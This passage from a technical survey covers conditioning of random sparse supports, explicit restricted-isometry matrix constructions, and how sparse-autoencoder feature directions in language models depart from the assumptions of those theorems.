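The theorems so far assume that every atom is equally likely to be active, which is rarely true in practice. In *Submatrices with non-uniformly selected random supports and insights into sparse approximation*, Ruetz and Schnass (2020) computed the codes of all 64-by-64 patches of a standard test image in a wavelet basis and counted how often each coefficient exceeded a threshold. Large wavelets, which describe coarse structure, were active far more often than small ones.

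They give each atom j its own probability p_j, with the probabilities adding up to k. Each atom is then active independently, and to get exactly k active atoms they discard all supports of any other size. Their bound replaces ‖A‖² k/n with a quantity that depends on the rates. For each atom i, they compute

Σ p_j⟨a_i, a_j⟩², summed over all j other than i,

which is the average total squared overlap of atom i with the active atoms. Let Q be the largest of these sums. If r is not too small, the deviation reaches r with probability at most

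216n exp(−min{r²/(4e²Q), r/(2μ)}).

The smallest allowed r depends on the norm of the matrix with off-diagonal entries √(p_i p_j)⟨a_i, a_j⟩. When the rates are equal, the requirements are again a coherence of order 1/log n and, in a tight frame, k of order d/log n.

The more often an atom is active, the smaller its overlaps with the other atoms have to be. An atom that is active half of the time and has an inner product of 0.3 with atom i adds 0.045 to the sum for i. In the running example, where the atoms are random and each is active about 1% of the time, all the other atoms together contribute about 0.052. At that rate, an atom with the same overlap of 0.3 would add less than 0.001.

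The bound guarantees a deviation below 1/2 with 99% probability only if μ is below about 0.014, which the Welch bound rules out for 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions. The model also allows atoms to differ only in how often they occur, and doesn't capture the tendency of features in real activations to occur together.

### Supports that avoid coherent pairs

All these theorems fail if the dictionary contains nearly parallel atoms, because random supports then include pairs of them. Wavelet dictionaries and similar systems develop this problem as they grow, since adding atoms makes the codes sparser but brings the coherence close to 1. If signals in practice seldom use two nearly parallel atoms at once, a uniformly random support is the wrong model for them.

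Schnass (2026), in *Conditioning of incoherent sub-dictionaries sampled from a coherent dictionary*, therefore changes how supports are drawn. Each atom enters independently with probability k/n, but we keep the resulting set only if every pair in it has an inner product of size at most μ₀. Otherwise we discard the whole set and draw again. For any r of at least 6k‖A‖²/n, the deviation of the final set exceeds r with probability at most

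54n exp(−min{r/(6μ₀), nr²/(36k‖A‖²)}).

The result doesn't depend on the dictionary's coherence μ, so μ can be arbitrarily close to 1. If the dictionary is close to a tight frame and μ₀ is of order 1/log n, the support is well conditioned with high probability for k of order d/log n. In the dictionary with two copies of one basis, μ₀ can even be 0, in which case the rule never selects both copies of a vector and every support is orthonormal.

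Discarding sets makes the choices of atoms dependent on each other, so the usual bounds for sums of independent random matrices no longer apply. Schnass instead reveals the choices one atom at a time. Given the choices so far, the next atom is active with probability at most k/n, because including it can only rule out other atoms. This bound lets Schnass use Freedman's inequality, a concentration bound for sums in which each term may depend on the earlier ones.

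The size k in the theorem is the expected number of atoms before any sets are discarded, so the final supports are smaller on average. If the 4,096 atoms form 64 groups of 64 near-copies, with little overlap between groups, the final supports contain about 25 atoms on average when k is 40. The theorem's constants are also still large. It requires about 2,400 dimensions per unit of k to guarantee a deviation below 1/2 with 99% probability for 4,096 atoms in a tight frame.

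Schnass proves that the active atoms are well conditioned, but doesn't prove that the code is unique or that l1 minimization finds it. The sampling rule restricts only pairs of active atoms, so an active atom can still have an inactive near-copy. If the copy is exact, the code is not unique, because we can swap one copy for the other. Tropp's uniqueness proof requires every inactive atom to have small inner products with the active ones. It also requires k < μ⁻²/2, which fails even for k = 1 when a near-copy makes μ close to 1.

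Suppose an active atom in the running example has an inner product of 0.99 with an inactive near-copy, and everything else is random. For k = 40, the near-copy alone prevents the shortest candidate from being a dual certificate for about 38% of sign patterns. l1 minimization may still succeed in those cases, because a different certificate can exist, but proving a recovery theorem would require constructing one.

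Noise makes the problem worse. If every active atom has such a near-copy, replacing all 40 atoms with their near-copies changes the signal by only about 14% of its length. The Pythia-160M SAE has a relative error of 41%, so we can't tell from the reconstruction which atom of each pair is active, however well conditioned the support is.

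## Explicit matrices that beat the square-root limit

Random-support theorems apply to a fixed dictionary, but they allow exceptions. To cover every sparse code, the dictionary must have the restricted isometry property. Almost every Gaussian matrix has this property for k within a logarithmic factor of d, but it is very hard to write down a specific matrix that provably has it for k much above √d. In 2007, Terence Tao posed the open problem of constructing such a matrix explicitly, meaning that a deterministic algorithm can compute its entries in polynomial time.

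The same difficulty affects any dictionary we can't choose, including one learned from data. We can't use a theorem about almost all random matrices to determine whether a particular matrix is one of the exceptions. A guarantee for that matrix needs either a computation or a proof that uses its structure.

### Checking a given matrix

Bandeira, Dobriban and colleagues (2012), in *Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard*, prove that no efficient test for restricted isometry works for every matrix unless P = NP. They start from the known NP-hard problem of deciding whether some k columns of an integer matrix are linearly dependent. If k integer columns are independent, the determinant of their Gram matrix is a positive integer, so it is at least 1, and the smallest eigenvalue stays above a tiny but known value. If the columns are dependent, the smallest eigenvalue is 0, which gives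 δ = 1 after the matrix is scaled down. A test for restricted isometry with δ just below 1 would then solve the original problem.

This proof needs a δ extremely close to 1, while the l1 theorem needs δ_2k below about 0.7. *Approximately certifying the restricted isometry property is hard* (Weed, 2017) covers every δ between 0 and 1. It shows that deciding whether a matrix has the property is NP-hard, even if we know that the matrix either has it or misses it by a constant factor in both k and δ.

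These results concern the hardest matrices, and random ones could be easier to certify. Ding, Kunisky and colleagues (2020), in *The Average-Case Time Complexity of Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property*, consider tests that never pass a matrix lacking the property and pass almost all Gaussian ones. Computing the coherence is such a test for k up to about √(d/log n). For k well above √d, they give evidence that any such test needs about n^(k²/d) time, ignoring logarithms in the exponent. Their evidence is a proof that low-degree polynomials of the matrix entries, which capture many known algorithms, can't distinguish a Gaussian matrix from one with a hidden sparse solution of Ah = 0 in less time.

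An algorithm by Koiran and Zouzias achieves this running time by checking only sets of r atoms, where r is smaller than k, and then bounding δ_k using the inequality δ_sr ≤ 2sδ_r. For a Gaussian matrix, δ_r is of order √(r log n/d). The bound on δ_k is about 2k/r times larger, and it is small once r is a large enough multiple of k² log n/d. With a million dimensions and k = 10,000, r must be above 100, and there are far too many sets of that size to check.

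### Polynomial phases

The standard explicit constructions come from number theory. Take a prime p and let d = p. For a and b between 0 and p − 1, let u_{a,b} be the atom whose entry at position x is

exp(2πi(ax² + bx)/p)/√p.

Two atoms with the same a are orthogonal. Two atoms with different a have an inner product of size exactly 1/√p, by a classical formula for Gauss sums. Polynomials of higher degree give more atoms, and Weil's bound limits the inner product of two such atoms to (r − 1)/√p, where r is the degree of the difference between their polynomials.

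For p = 769, there are 591,361 quadratic atoms with a coherence of 0.036. The coherence rule guarantees unique codes up to k = 14, close to its limit of 15 for any dictionary with 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions.

These atoms nearly meet the Welch bound, so to get past √d, a proof needs a better estimate of δ_k than Gershgorin's.

### Cancellation between phases

Bourgain, Dilworth and colleagues (2010), in *Explicit constructions of RIP matrices and related problems*, were the first to pass √d. They kept the quadratic atoms but also used the phases of the inner products, meaning their directions in the complex plane. For atoms with different values of a, the phase depends mainly on

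(b₁ − b₂)²/(4(a₁ − a₂)), calculated modulo p.

If the phases in a block of the Gram matrix point in many directions, the entries partly cancel.

It would be hard to prove this for all sparse codes directly, because their weights can be anything. Bourgain and colleagues reduce the problem to sums in which all weights are equal. A dictionary has the flat restricted isometry property with constant θ if, for any two disjoint sets I and J of at most k atoms,

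|⟨sum of the atoms in I, sum of the atoms in J⟩| ≤ θ√(|I||J|).

This implies that δ_k is at most 150θ log k. The log k factor comes from treating a general code as a combination of layers, each with weights of similar size.

If I and J each contain √p atoms, the inner product of their sums has p terms of size at most 1/√p. Without cancellation, the inner product could reach √p, which corresponds to θ = 1. So if cancellation reduces this bound by any positive power of p, θ is small at k = √p.

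Whether the phases cancel depends on the additive structure of the values of b. The additive energy of a set B is the number of ways to choose b₁, b₂, b₃ and b₄ from B with b₁ + b₂ = b₃ + b₄. It is at most |B|³. For {1, 2, 3, 4} the energy is 44, but for {1, 2, 4, 8} it is 28, because two pairs have the same sum only if they contain the same numbers. *Explicit Matrices with the Restricted Isometry Property* (Mixon, 2014) explains how low energy produces cancellation. If two sets of √p values have energies below the maximum by a factor of p^γ, the sum of the phases between them is smaller than the trivial bound by a factor of at least p^(γ/4).

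Bourgain and colleagues therefore allow only values of b whose digits in a certain base are all less than half the base. Adding two such numbers never produces a carry, so they add like vectors of small integers. Every large set of these numbers has low energy. This argument is too weak if the atoms use many values of a with few values of b each. A separate argument covers that case, using the differences a₁ − a₂ in the phase formula.

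The result is a very small δ_k at k ≈ √p. The inequality δ_sk ≤ 2sδ_k then extends this to sparsity sk, with a bound 2s times larger. Mixon points out that this inequality can't take the sparsity past about d^(3/4), because even the best matrices can't have δ_k much smaller than d^(−1/4) at k = √d.

The actual gains were much smaller than that. This table gives the exponent α for which k grows like d^α, ignoring logarithms and other factors that grow more slowly than any power of d:

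| Year | Method | Exponent α |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2007 | Low coherence | 1/2 |
| 2010 | Cancellation of phases | 1/2 + 5.51 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| 2011 | Cancellation, with a better choice of atoms | 1/2 + 9.08 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 2021 | Cancellation, with better additive combinatorics | 1/2 + 8.15 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2026 | Few large inner products | 2/3 |

In 2021, Ford, Kutzarova and Shakan, in *Explicit RIP matrices*, kept the 2011 construction by Bourgain and colleagues but used two improved theorems from additive combinatorics in the proof. One of them raised an exponent in the proof from 1/10,430 to 1/3. Even so, the factor d^(8.15 × 10⁻⁸) reaches 2 only when d has about 3.7 million digits. These papers showed that √d is not a true barrier, but they didn't provide a usable matrix.

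### The Paley matrix

Number theorists expect far more cancellation than they can prove. For one well-known dictionary, a standard conjecture would be enough to pass √d.

The Paley matrix has p + 1 atoms in (p + 1)/2 dimensions, where p is a prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. It consists of the rows of the p-by-p Fourier matrix whose index is a square modulo p, rescaled, plus one coordinate vector as an extra column. Every inner product between two atoms is 1/√p or −1/√p, so the coherence equals the Welch bound. For two Fourier columns, the sign depends on whether the difference between their column numbers is a square modulo p. For p = 5, the atoms point along the six diagonals of an icosahedron, and their inner products have the same signs as in the earlier table of six atoms with inner products of ±0.3.

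*Sparse Signal Processing with Frame Theory* (2012) shows that any d of these atoms in d dimensions are linearly independent. With p = 1,549, there are 1,550 atoms in 775 dimensions, and every code with up to 387 active atoms is unique. The coherence rule guarantees uniqueness only up to 20 active atoms. This explicit construction therefore gives unique codes, but it still lacks a proof that sets of atoms are also far from dependent.

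Bandeira, Fickus, Mixon and Wong conjecture in *The road to deterministic matrices with the restricted isometry property* (2012) that the Paley matrix has this property for k up to p divided by a power of log p. In *A conditional construction of restricted isometries* (2014), Bandeira, Mixon and Moreira prove a weaker version, assuming an older conjecture about the differences between pairs of numbers in any set of more than p^α numbers. The older conjecture states that about as many of these differences are squares as non-squares, and that the two counts differ by at most the number of pairs divided by a power of the set's size. If this holds for some α below 1/2, the Paley matrix has restricted isometry for k = d^γ with some γ above 1/2.

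*On the restricted isometry property of the Paley matrix* (2020) extends the conditional result to all odd primes. In *On Compressed Sensing Matrices Breaking the Square-Root Bottleneck* (2020), Satake and Gu replace squares with higher powers, which raises n/d from 2 to roughly the power used. They also list a result by Arian and Yilmaz that reaches k just under p^(5/7)/2 for the remaining odd primes, under a different conjecture.

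The conjectures will be hard to remove because restricted isometry for the Paley matrix has consequences in number theory. Suppose w numbers have only non-squares as their differences. The corresponding atoms all have inner products of −1/√p, so their Gram matrix has an eigenvalue of 1 − (w − 1)/√p, and δ_w is at least (w − 1)/√p. A proof that δ_k is below 1/√2 at k = √p would therefore limit w to about √(p/2). This matches the best known bound, which took number theorists decades to reach. *Randomstrasse101* (Bandeira, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2026) still lists both the Paley matrix conjecture and the expected bound on w, a power of log p, as open problems.

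### Exponentially many atoms

In all these constructions, the number of atoms n is at most a fixed power of d. Random matrices also work when n is exponentially large in √d. In *Explicit construction of RIP matrices is Ramsey-hard*, Gamarnik (2018) shows that an explicit matrix that does the same would solve a problem in Ramsey theory, which studies the patterns that any large enough structure must contain.

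Suppose a real dictionary has restricted isometry for some k of at least 2√d + 1. Colour the line between each pair of atoms blue if their inner product is above 1/(2√d), red if it is below −1/(2√d), and white otherwise. If 2√d + 1 atoms had only blue lines between them, their equally weighted sum would have at least twice the squared length of its code, so δ_k would be at least 1, contradicting restricted isometry. If they had only red lines between them, the squared length of the sum would be zero or negative, which is also a contradiction. By an argument like the proof of the Welch bound, any 2d atoms include a pair whose inner product exceeds 1/(2√d) in absolute value, so any set of atoms with only white lines between them has fewer than 2d members.

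The colouring therefore has no single-coloured group of 2d or more atoms. With random matrices, d can be of order log²n. A random colouring also avoids large single-coloured groups, but Gamarnik wrote in 2018 that an explicit colouring this good seemed out of reach. A construction by DeVore comes close to k = √d when d is a power of log n, but the argument requires k slightly above 2√d.

### A few large inner products

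Until 2026, researchers looked for matrices with the lowest possible coherence and then tried to prove cancellation. Kümmerle and Mixon describe a construction that relies on neither minimal coherence nor cancellation and reaches k close to d^(2/3). OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved the theorem in one attempt. Kümmerle and Mixon then worked out the general method behind the proof and found its limits. AI models also formalized all the paper's theorems, and the proof checker Lean has verified this formal version, which doesn't cover the construction's running time.

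Gershgorin's theorem can give far too loose a bound on the eigenvalues, even when nothing cancels. Suppose one atom has an inner product of 0.1 with each of 49 others, which are orthogonal to each other. The off-diagonal entries in its row sum to 4.9, so Gershgorin's theorem allows an eigenvalue of 5.9. The eigenvalues actually lie between 0.3 and 1.7, because they differ from 1 by at most 0.1 × √49 = 0.7. Changing the signs of the inner products makes no difference. A row with many large entries has little effect on the eigenvalues if the other rows don't have many too.

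The method splits the off-diagonal entries of a k-by-k block of the Gram matrix in two:

- Entries of size at most ν go to Gershgorin's theorem, which bounds their contribution by kν.
- The larger entries, of size at most μ, define a graph that joins two atoms if their inner product is large. If every set of s ≤ k atoms has at most a constant times s^(3/2) joined pairs, the flat sums bound the contribution of these entries by a constant times μ√k log(2k).

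With μ near d^(−1/3) and ν near d^(−2/3), both contributions stay small until k approaches d^(2/3). This μ is much larger than the Welch bound of about d^(−1/2), and most inner products must be much smaller than μ.

Such dictionaries come from strongly regular graphs. In these graphs, every point has the same number of neighbours, and the number of neighbours that two points share depends only on whether they are joined. The adjacency matrix has only two distinct eigenvalues apart from the one belonging to the all-ones vector. Rescaling the projection onto either of their eigenspaces gives a Gram matrix whose inner products take only two values, one for joined pairs and one for unjoined pairs.

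Kümmerle and Mixon use a graph with p⁴ points, where p is a prime that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. A point has four coordinates (x, y, z, r) modulo p, and two points are joined if their differences satisfy

x² + y² + z² − r² = 0.

The dictionary has d = (p − 1)(p² + 1) dimensions, about p³. Two joined atoms have an inner product of about −1/p, and any other two have an inner product of 1/(p² + 1). With p = 11, for example, there are 14,641 atoms in 1,220 dimensions, with inner products of about −0.091 and 0.008. The Welch bound for this size is 0.027.

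### Removing the dense clusters

Restricted isometry breaks down for the full dictionary at k = p, which is only about d^(1/3), because some of its atoms form dense clusters. The graph contains straight lines of p points that are all joined to each other. The Gram matrix of the atoms on such a line has an eigenvalue of p/(p² + 1), or 0.09 for p = 11, so these 11 atoms are nearly dependent.

A theorem about spheres identifies the clusters to avoid. A point (x, y, z, r) can stand for a sphere with centre (x, y, z) and signed radius r, and two points are joined if their spheres touch. In *Sphere tangencies, line incidences, and Lie's line-sphere correspondence*, Zahl (2020) turns contacts between spheres into intersections between lines, which mathematicians understand better. Zahl proves that, for any set of s ≤ p² points, either at most a constant times s^(3/2) of the graph's straight lines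 contain two or more of the points, or the set has at least √s points on each of two conics (curves such as circles and hyperbolas), where every point on one conic is joined to every point on the other.

So it is enough to choose points with only a few on any line or conic. For each (x, y, z), Kümmerle and Mixon keep only the values r = N(x, y, z) + t for L fixed values of t. Here N is a cubic polynomial that remains cubic along every line, so a line contains at most 3L of the chosen points and a conic at most 6L. This leaves Lp³ atoms, about L per dimension, and L can grow as slowly as we like.

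The proof gives restricted isometry for k up to p²/(log p)⁶. Like the earlier constructions, this one is a result about growth rates. The bound exceeds √d only when d is above about 10⁶⁰, although a slower-growing L would reduce the power of the logarithm.

### The limit for methods that ignore signs

Researchers had believed that a proof using only the sizes of the inner products could not pass √d. Kümmerle and Mixon show that the limit for such proofs is d^(2/3). Let Δ_k be the value that the largest deviation would take if all inner products were made positive. It is at least δ_k, and methods that ignore signs can only bound δ_k by bounding Δ_k. Three facts limit how small Δ_k can be:

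- By the calculation behind the Welch bound, the squared inner products of an atom with all others sum to at least n/d − 1 on average.
- The k − 1 largest inner products of any atom have squares that sum to at most Δ_k², since they form a column of a block. All its other inner products are therefore at most Δ_k/√(k − 1) in size.
- Giving equal weights to the atoms in a block and averaging over all blocks shows that the average size of an inner product is at most Δ_k/(k − 1).

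By the second and third facts, the average sum of squares per atom is at most Δ_k²(1 + (n − 1)/(k − 1)^(3/2)). Combined with the first fact, this means that when n is much larger than d, Δ_k² must be at least about k^(3/2)/d, so Δ_k² can be small only if k is well below d^(2/3).

The exact inequality is also informative at ordinary sizes. For any 4,096 unit-length atoms in 768 dimensions, it gives Δ_80 ≥ 0.80. Cai and Zhang's theorem requires a value below 1/√2, so no method that ignores signs can use it to guarantee l1 recovery for k = 40. Such a method could reach k = 33 at most, or k = 57 for uniqueness alone. The polytope argument, which uses the signs, reaches k = 45 for a typical Gaussian dictionary.

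However, using the signs of the inner products would not improve the result for the new matrices. In a large enough matrix of this kind, some atom has many inner products of size μ. A block formed by this atom and k − 1 of those neighbours has a column of length μ√(k − 1), whatever the signs are, so δ_k is at least μ√(k − 1) until that bound reaches 1. With μ near d^(−1/3), k can't pass d^(2/3). Kümmerle and Mixon leave finding explicit matrices that pass this limit as an open problem. They suggest keeping Gershgorin's theorem for the small entries and using cancellation for the large ones.

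### Coherence and the arrangement of overlaps

The full dictionary of p⁴ atoms and the selected one have about the same coherence, 1/p, but restricted isometry fails at about d^(1/3) in the full dictionary and holds nearly up to d^(2/3) in the selected one. This difference depends on whether the large inner products form clusters. Low coherence also doesn't rule out small dependent sets, as the spikes and sinusoids show. Kümmerle and Mixon note that dictionaries with minimal coherence often have dependent sets of about √d atoms.

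A dictionary with moderately high coherence may therefore still satisfy restricted isometry at sparsity levels well above those the coherence rule guarantees. A more informative check is to add up each atom's k − 1 largest squared inner products with other atoms and take the square root. The largest result across all atoms is a lower bound on δ_k, and computing it requires only the Gram matrix. A low value would not prove restricted isometry, because the check is done one atom at a time and can miss a cluster of atoms that overlap only moderately with each other.

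## How learned feature directions differ from random ones

The typical-case theorems assume independent atoms spread evenly over all directions, supports chosen without regard to geometry, generic coefficients, exact sparsity and one direction per feature. Each of these assumptions needs to be checked for a trained network.

### Known and learned dictionaries

The theorems also assume that we know A, whereas an SAE only estimates it. Measurements of an SAE's atoms therefore describe the network only if those atoms match the network's feature directions.

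The basic equation has some support. Klindt and colleagues gave a vision transformer images of an elephant, of a pink ball and of both together, and the activation for the combined image was close to the sum of the other two. But recovering the individual terms of such a sum is harder. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, trained SAEs with 16,384 atoms, about 40 of them active at a time, on layer 8 of Pythia-160M. They repeated the training with three random seeds and looked for each atom's closest match in another run:

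| Type of SAE | Average cosine of the closest match | Atoms with a match above 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JumpReLU (keeps entries above a learned threshold) | 0.71 | 24.8% |
| TopK | 0.55 | 8.9% |
| BatchTopK (keeps the largest entries in a batch of inputs) | 0.44 | 6.0% |
| Matryoshka (trains nested dictionaries) | 0.43 | 3.1% |

Two unrelated random dictionaries of this size would score about 0.14, so the runs find some common structure. But most atoms in one run have no close counterpart in the next. Either each run finds a different selection of the network's features, or many atoms aren't features of the network. The atoms found also depend on the size of the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares two SAEs trained on GPT-2, one with 768 atoms and one with 1,536. In the larger SAE, 657 atoms resemble nothing in the smaller one.

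Training causes part of the problem. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* that gradient descent can get stuck in a solution where one SAE unit fires for several features while another never fires. The first unit's atom is then a weighted sum of several feature directions.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that an atom can match a true feature direction but almost never activate, because its encoder entry falls outside the top k. Good scores on standard evaluations are also weak evidence that the atoms are right. Shi and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several tests.

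### Uneven directions and near-opposite pairs

The angles between feature directions depend partly on a choice of coordinates. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* that we can multiply a language model's final activations by an invertible matrix G and undo this in the output layer. This leaves the model's predictions unchanged but changes the angles, the coherence and the restricted isometry constants. The uniqueness of a sparse code doesn't depend on G. Hu and colleagues choose the G that makes all singular values of the dictionary equal. But an SAE measures its error in the original coordinates, so the original angles still matter when there is noise.

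In those coordinates, learned atoms are spread unevenly. Fel, Wang and colleagues (*Into the Rabbit Hull*, 2025) trained an SAE with 32,000 atoms, 8 of them active per token, on the 768-dimensional activations of DINOv2-Base. They compared its dictionary with a random one and one built for low coherence. Most pairs of learned atoms were nearly orthogonal, but large inner products were more common than in either comparison dictionary. The singular values also fell faster, so the atoms concentrate in some directions and almost none lie in others. Every atom in this SAE must be a weighted average of real activations, which probably accounts for some of the unevenness. Abbara and colleagues showed that uneven singular values need not affect the l1 threshold when there is no noise.

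Atoms would also depart from isotropy if they all shared a component, but the evidence suggests that any such component is small. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) reports that 1,000 randomly sampled SAE atoms had an average cosine of 0.0007 at layer 9 and 0.0014 at layer 20 of a language model. If every atom had the same inner product c with one common direction, the average would be c², so c is at most about 0.04, compared with 0.2 in the earlier examples of a harmful shared component. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) similarly finds atoms at 88 to 94 degrees from the mean activation.

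Token embeddings, the vectors a language model assigns to its input tokens, differ from random directions. According to *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025), the cosines between them are mostly positive in almost every model examined. This can happen when the vectors share a component. An SAE's learned offset b can represent such a component so that the atoms don't have to.

Fel and colleagues also found pairs of atoms that point in nearly opposite directions, such as one for white shirts and one for black shirts. These pairs bring the coherence close to 1, compared with about 0.22 for the same number of random atoms in the same dimension. For signed codes, an opposite atom is as bad as a duplicate, because a weight of 1 on one atom equals a weight of −1 on the other. Nonnegative codes rule out this exchange, but we can still add equal weights to both atoms without changing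 the signal. Doing so raises the sum of the weights, so minimizing the sum removes the ambiguity.

### Features with more than one dimension

Some features need more than one direction. The months of the year, for example, can form a circle in activation space, and a single direction can't represent a position on a circle.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small SAEs on points from a circle. SAEs with more atoms available used more of them to cover the circle, and each atom covered a shorter arc. If 24 atoms are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours have an inner product of 0.97, and any three atoms are linearly dependent because they lie in one plane. A typical point in the plane then has 264 different two-atom codes, 66 of them nonnegative. Of the nonnegative codes, the one with the smallest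 sum of weights uses the two atoms on either side of the point.

If a 40-atom code includes two atoms from such a circle, they can be exchanged for others on the circle in the same way, whatever the other 38 atoms are. Almost-sure uniqueness therefore fails for every choice of coefficients.

It is unclear how common this is in real SAEs. Michaud and colleagues simulated an SAE with 100 million atoms. One frequent circular or similarly curved feature absorbed so many of them that the SAE found only 3 million features. But when they let the points also vary in distance from the centre, their SAEs stopped adding atoms early. They leave open which case describes trained networks.

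### Features that are active most of the time

The random-support theorems work best when every atom is rarely active. But in SAEs with thousands of atoms, some atoms are active on a tenth to a half of all tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studies such dense atoms in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Some of these atoms track the position in a sentence or paragraph, and others track the part of speech or the first letter of the next token.

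Sun and colleagues tested whether training creates dense atoms by accident. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense atoms from the activations at layer 25 and trained a new SAE on what remained. It learned almost no dense atoms, whether the dictionary had 16,384 or 32,768 atoms. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by the same number of ordinary atoms, the new SAE did learn dense atoms. The dense atoms therefore reflect a signal in the activations and are not an accident of training.

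Most atoms that fire on more than 30% of tokens have a partner pointing in almost exactly the opposite direction, with a cosine below −0.9. Each pair describes the positive and negative sides of one axis. DINOv2 has a similar mixture. Fel and colleagues found three atoms that fire across the whole dataset and mark whether an image patch lies on the left, on the right or at the bottom.

In the bound by Ruetz and Schnass, an atom that fires on 30% of inputs counts 30 times as much as one that fires on 1%. But if the dense atoms span only a few dimensions, we can describe the part of the activation in their span separately and apply the sparse theory to the remainder, with a slightly smaller d.

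The remainder is still only approximately sparse. The SAEs of Costa and Tolooshams leave 8% to 13% of the variance unexplained. Hu and colleagues reduce this to about 0.1% in three larger language models, using SAEs with enough atoms for the amount of data. A small error makes uniqueness more useful, but it doesn't show that the atoms are the features the network uses, because a large enough dictionary can fit activations well in more than one way.

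### An atom that is the sum of two others

If one atom is the sum of two others, uniqueness of the sparse code fails for every choice of coefficients, not just for a set of zero volume.

Let a₁ and a₂ be orthogonal directions for "red" and "triangle", and suppose the dictionary also has an atom for "red triangle", a₃ = (a₁ + a₂)/√2. For any weights u and v,

u a₁ + v a₂ = (u − v) a₁ + √2 v a₃.

Every signal built from a₁ and a₂ can therefore also be written using a₁ and a₃, or a₂ and a₃. For example, 3a₁ + 2a₂ is also a₁ + 2.83a₃. The dimension count fails because the pairs {a₁, a₂} and {a₁, a₃} span the same plane. Larger codes have the same problem, since a 40-atom code that includes a₁ and a₂ can be rewritten with a₃ in place of a₂ and still use at most 40 atoms.

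When u is at least v, both codes have nonnegative weights, so a nonnegativity constraint doesn't distinguish them. l1 minimization selects the code with the composite atom, because its weights, 1 and 2.83, sum to 3.83, while the weights 3 and 2 sum to 5. The same is true for any two different atoms with positive weights, because the length of a₁ + a₂, which replaces √2 in the general case, is always below 2. So l1 minimization never returns "red" and "triangle" separately when both are present.

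The correct code depends on whether the network represents "red triangle" as its own feature. We can't determine this from a single activation, but we might be able to from many, for instance if red objects and triangles also occur separately, with strengths that vary independently.

The composite atom doesn't have to point exactly along a₁ + a₂. Suppose a₃ has a cosine of 0.95 with a₁ + a₂, and the code has 40 nearly orthogonal atoms with equal weights. Replacing a₁ and a₂ by a suitable multiple of a₃ changes the signal by about 7% of its length, well below the 41% error of the Pythia-160M SAE in the running example.

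SAE training encourages composite atoms because one of them can replace two separate atoms when both features are present at similar strength, which reduces the number of active atoms. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* shows that the objective can favour merged atoms even when optimization succeeds and there is enough data. In the bad solutions that Tang and colleagues describe, the merged atom replaces the separate ones. A larger dictionary has room for all three, and the code is then ambiguous because the merged atom and the two separate atoms can represent the same input.

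The saving is largest for features that often occur together, so we should expect composite atoms for the features where they cause ambiguity most often. In the running example, a random 40-atom support contains both a₁ and a₂ about once in 11,000 draws. If red triangles appear in 1% of the inputs, the ambiguity is more than 100 times as common.

### Similar atoms that fire together

A support can be well conditioned even when the dictionary has nearly parallel atoms, as long as the support doesn't include them together, as in Schnass's theorem. The main problem arises when similar atoms tend to be active on the same input.

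Suppose the 4,096 atoms of the running example form 2,048 pairs, with an inner product of 0.95 inside each pair. A random 40-atom support contains 0.19 complete pairs on average, and about 83% of supports contain none. If an active atom's partner is also active half of the time, a 40-atom support from the same dictionary contains ten complete pairs on average, so supports that were rare under random selection become typical. The Gram matrix of each pair has an eigenvalue of 0.05, so an error in the signal can become about 4.5 times as large in the code.

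The bound by Ruetz and Schnass weights each squared overlap by the other atom's overall rate. If features depend on each other, the rate that matters is the one among inputs where atom i is active, and the sum becomes

Σ P(j active, given i active) ⟨a_i, a_j⟩².

The partner in the example has a squared overlap of 0.90, so it adds 0.009 to the sum at a rate of 1% and 0.45 at a conditional rate of one half. All the other atoms together add only about 0.05.

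If similar atoms fire together, the theorem fails on ordinary inputs, and testing the dictionary on thousands of uniformly random supports won't reveal the failure. This departure is worse than the others because it has no simple correction. We can correct for the others by removing a shared direction, describing dense features separately or rescaling uneven singular values.

In the same formula, an atom that never fires together with atom i adds nothing to the sum, however similar the two are. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) calls overlap between features that rarely or never occur together "incidental" interference. If training limited overlap to such features and made co-occurring features orthogonal, a learned dictionary would be better than a random one on the supports that occur in practice. A 768-dimensional space can easily hold 40 orthogonal atoms.

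### What training does to co-occurring features

To measure a network's feature directions, we need a network whose features we know. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) built one by training an autoencoder to compress lists of the words that appear in Wikipedia passages. The features are 10,000 words, each present or absent, and the network has to store them in a few hundred dimensions.

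Words that occur together received similar directions. With 200 dimensions, the words clustered by topic. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the twelve months formed a circle, with "Christmas" close to December. The topic clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is standard for language models.

Learned feature directions overlap because overlap can help reconstruction. When the network reconstructs the word "Christmas", it picks up some interference from "December", which adds to the right answer if the two words usually occur together. In 81% of passages containing "Beatles", the surrounding words improved the reconstruction of that word. Sharing directions also reduces the sum of the squared weights, which is about n when n features are stored as separate directions of length one, but only d for a projection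 onto the d most important directions of the data.

So the damaging correlation does occur in this network. However, the network is small and its only task is to read its features back, whereas a language model has to do more with its features.

For SAEs, the answer depends on the encoder. Costa and Tolooshams explain why with a simple case. Suppose the encoder uses the atoms themselves, so that the code on a support S is x_S = A_Sᵀy, where A_S contains the active atoms. The best code on that support satisfies A_Sᵀ(y − A_S x_S) = 0. Combining the two equations gives

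A_SᵀA_S x_S = x_S.

If the codes that occur on S point in enough different directions, A_SᵀA_S must be the identity, so the active atoms are orthogonal. This constraint applies only to atoms that are active together.

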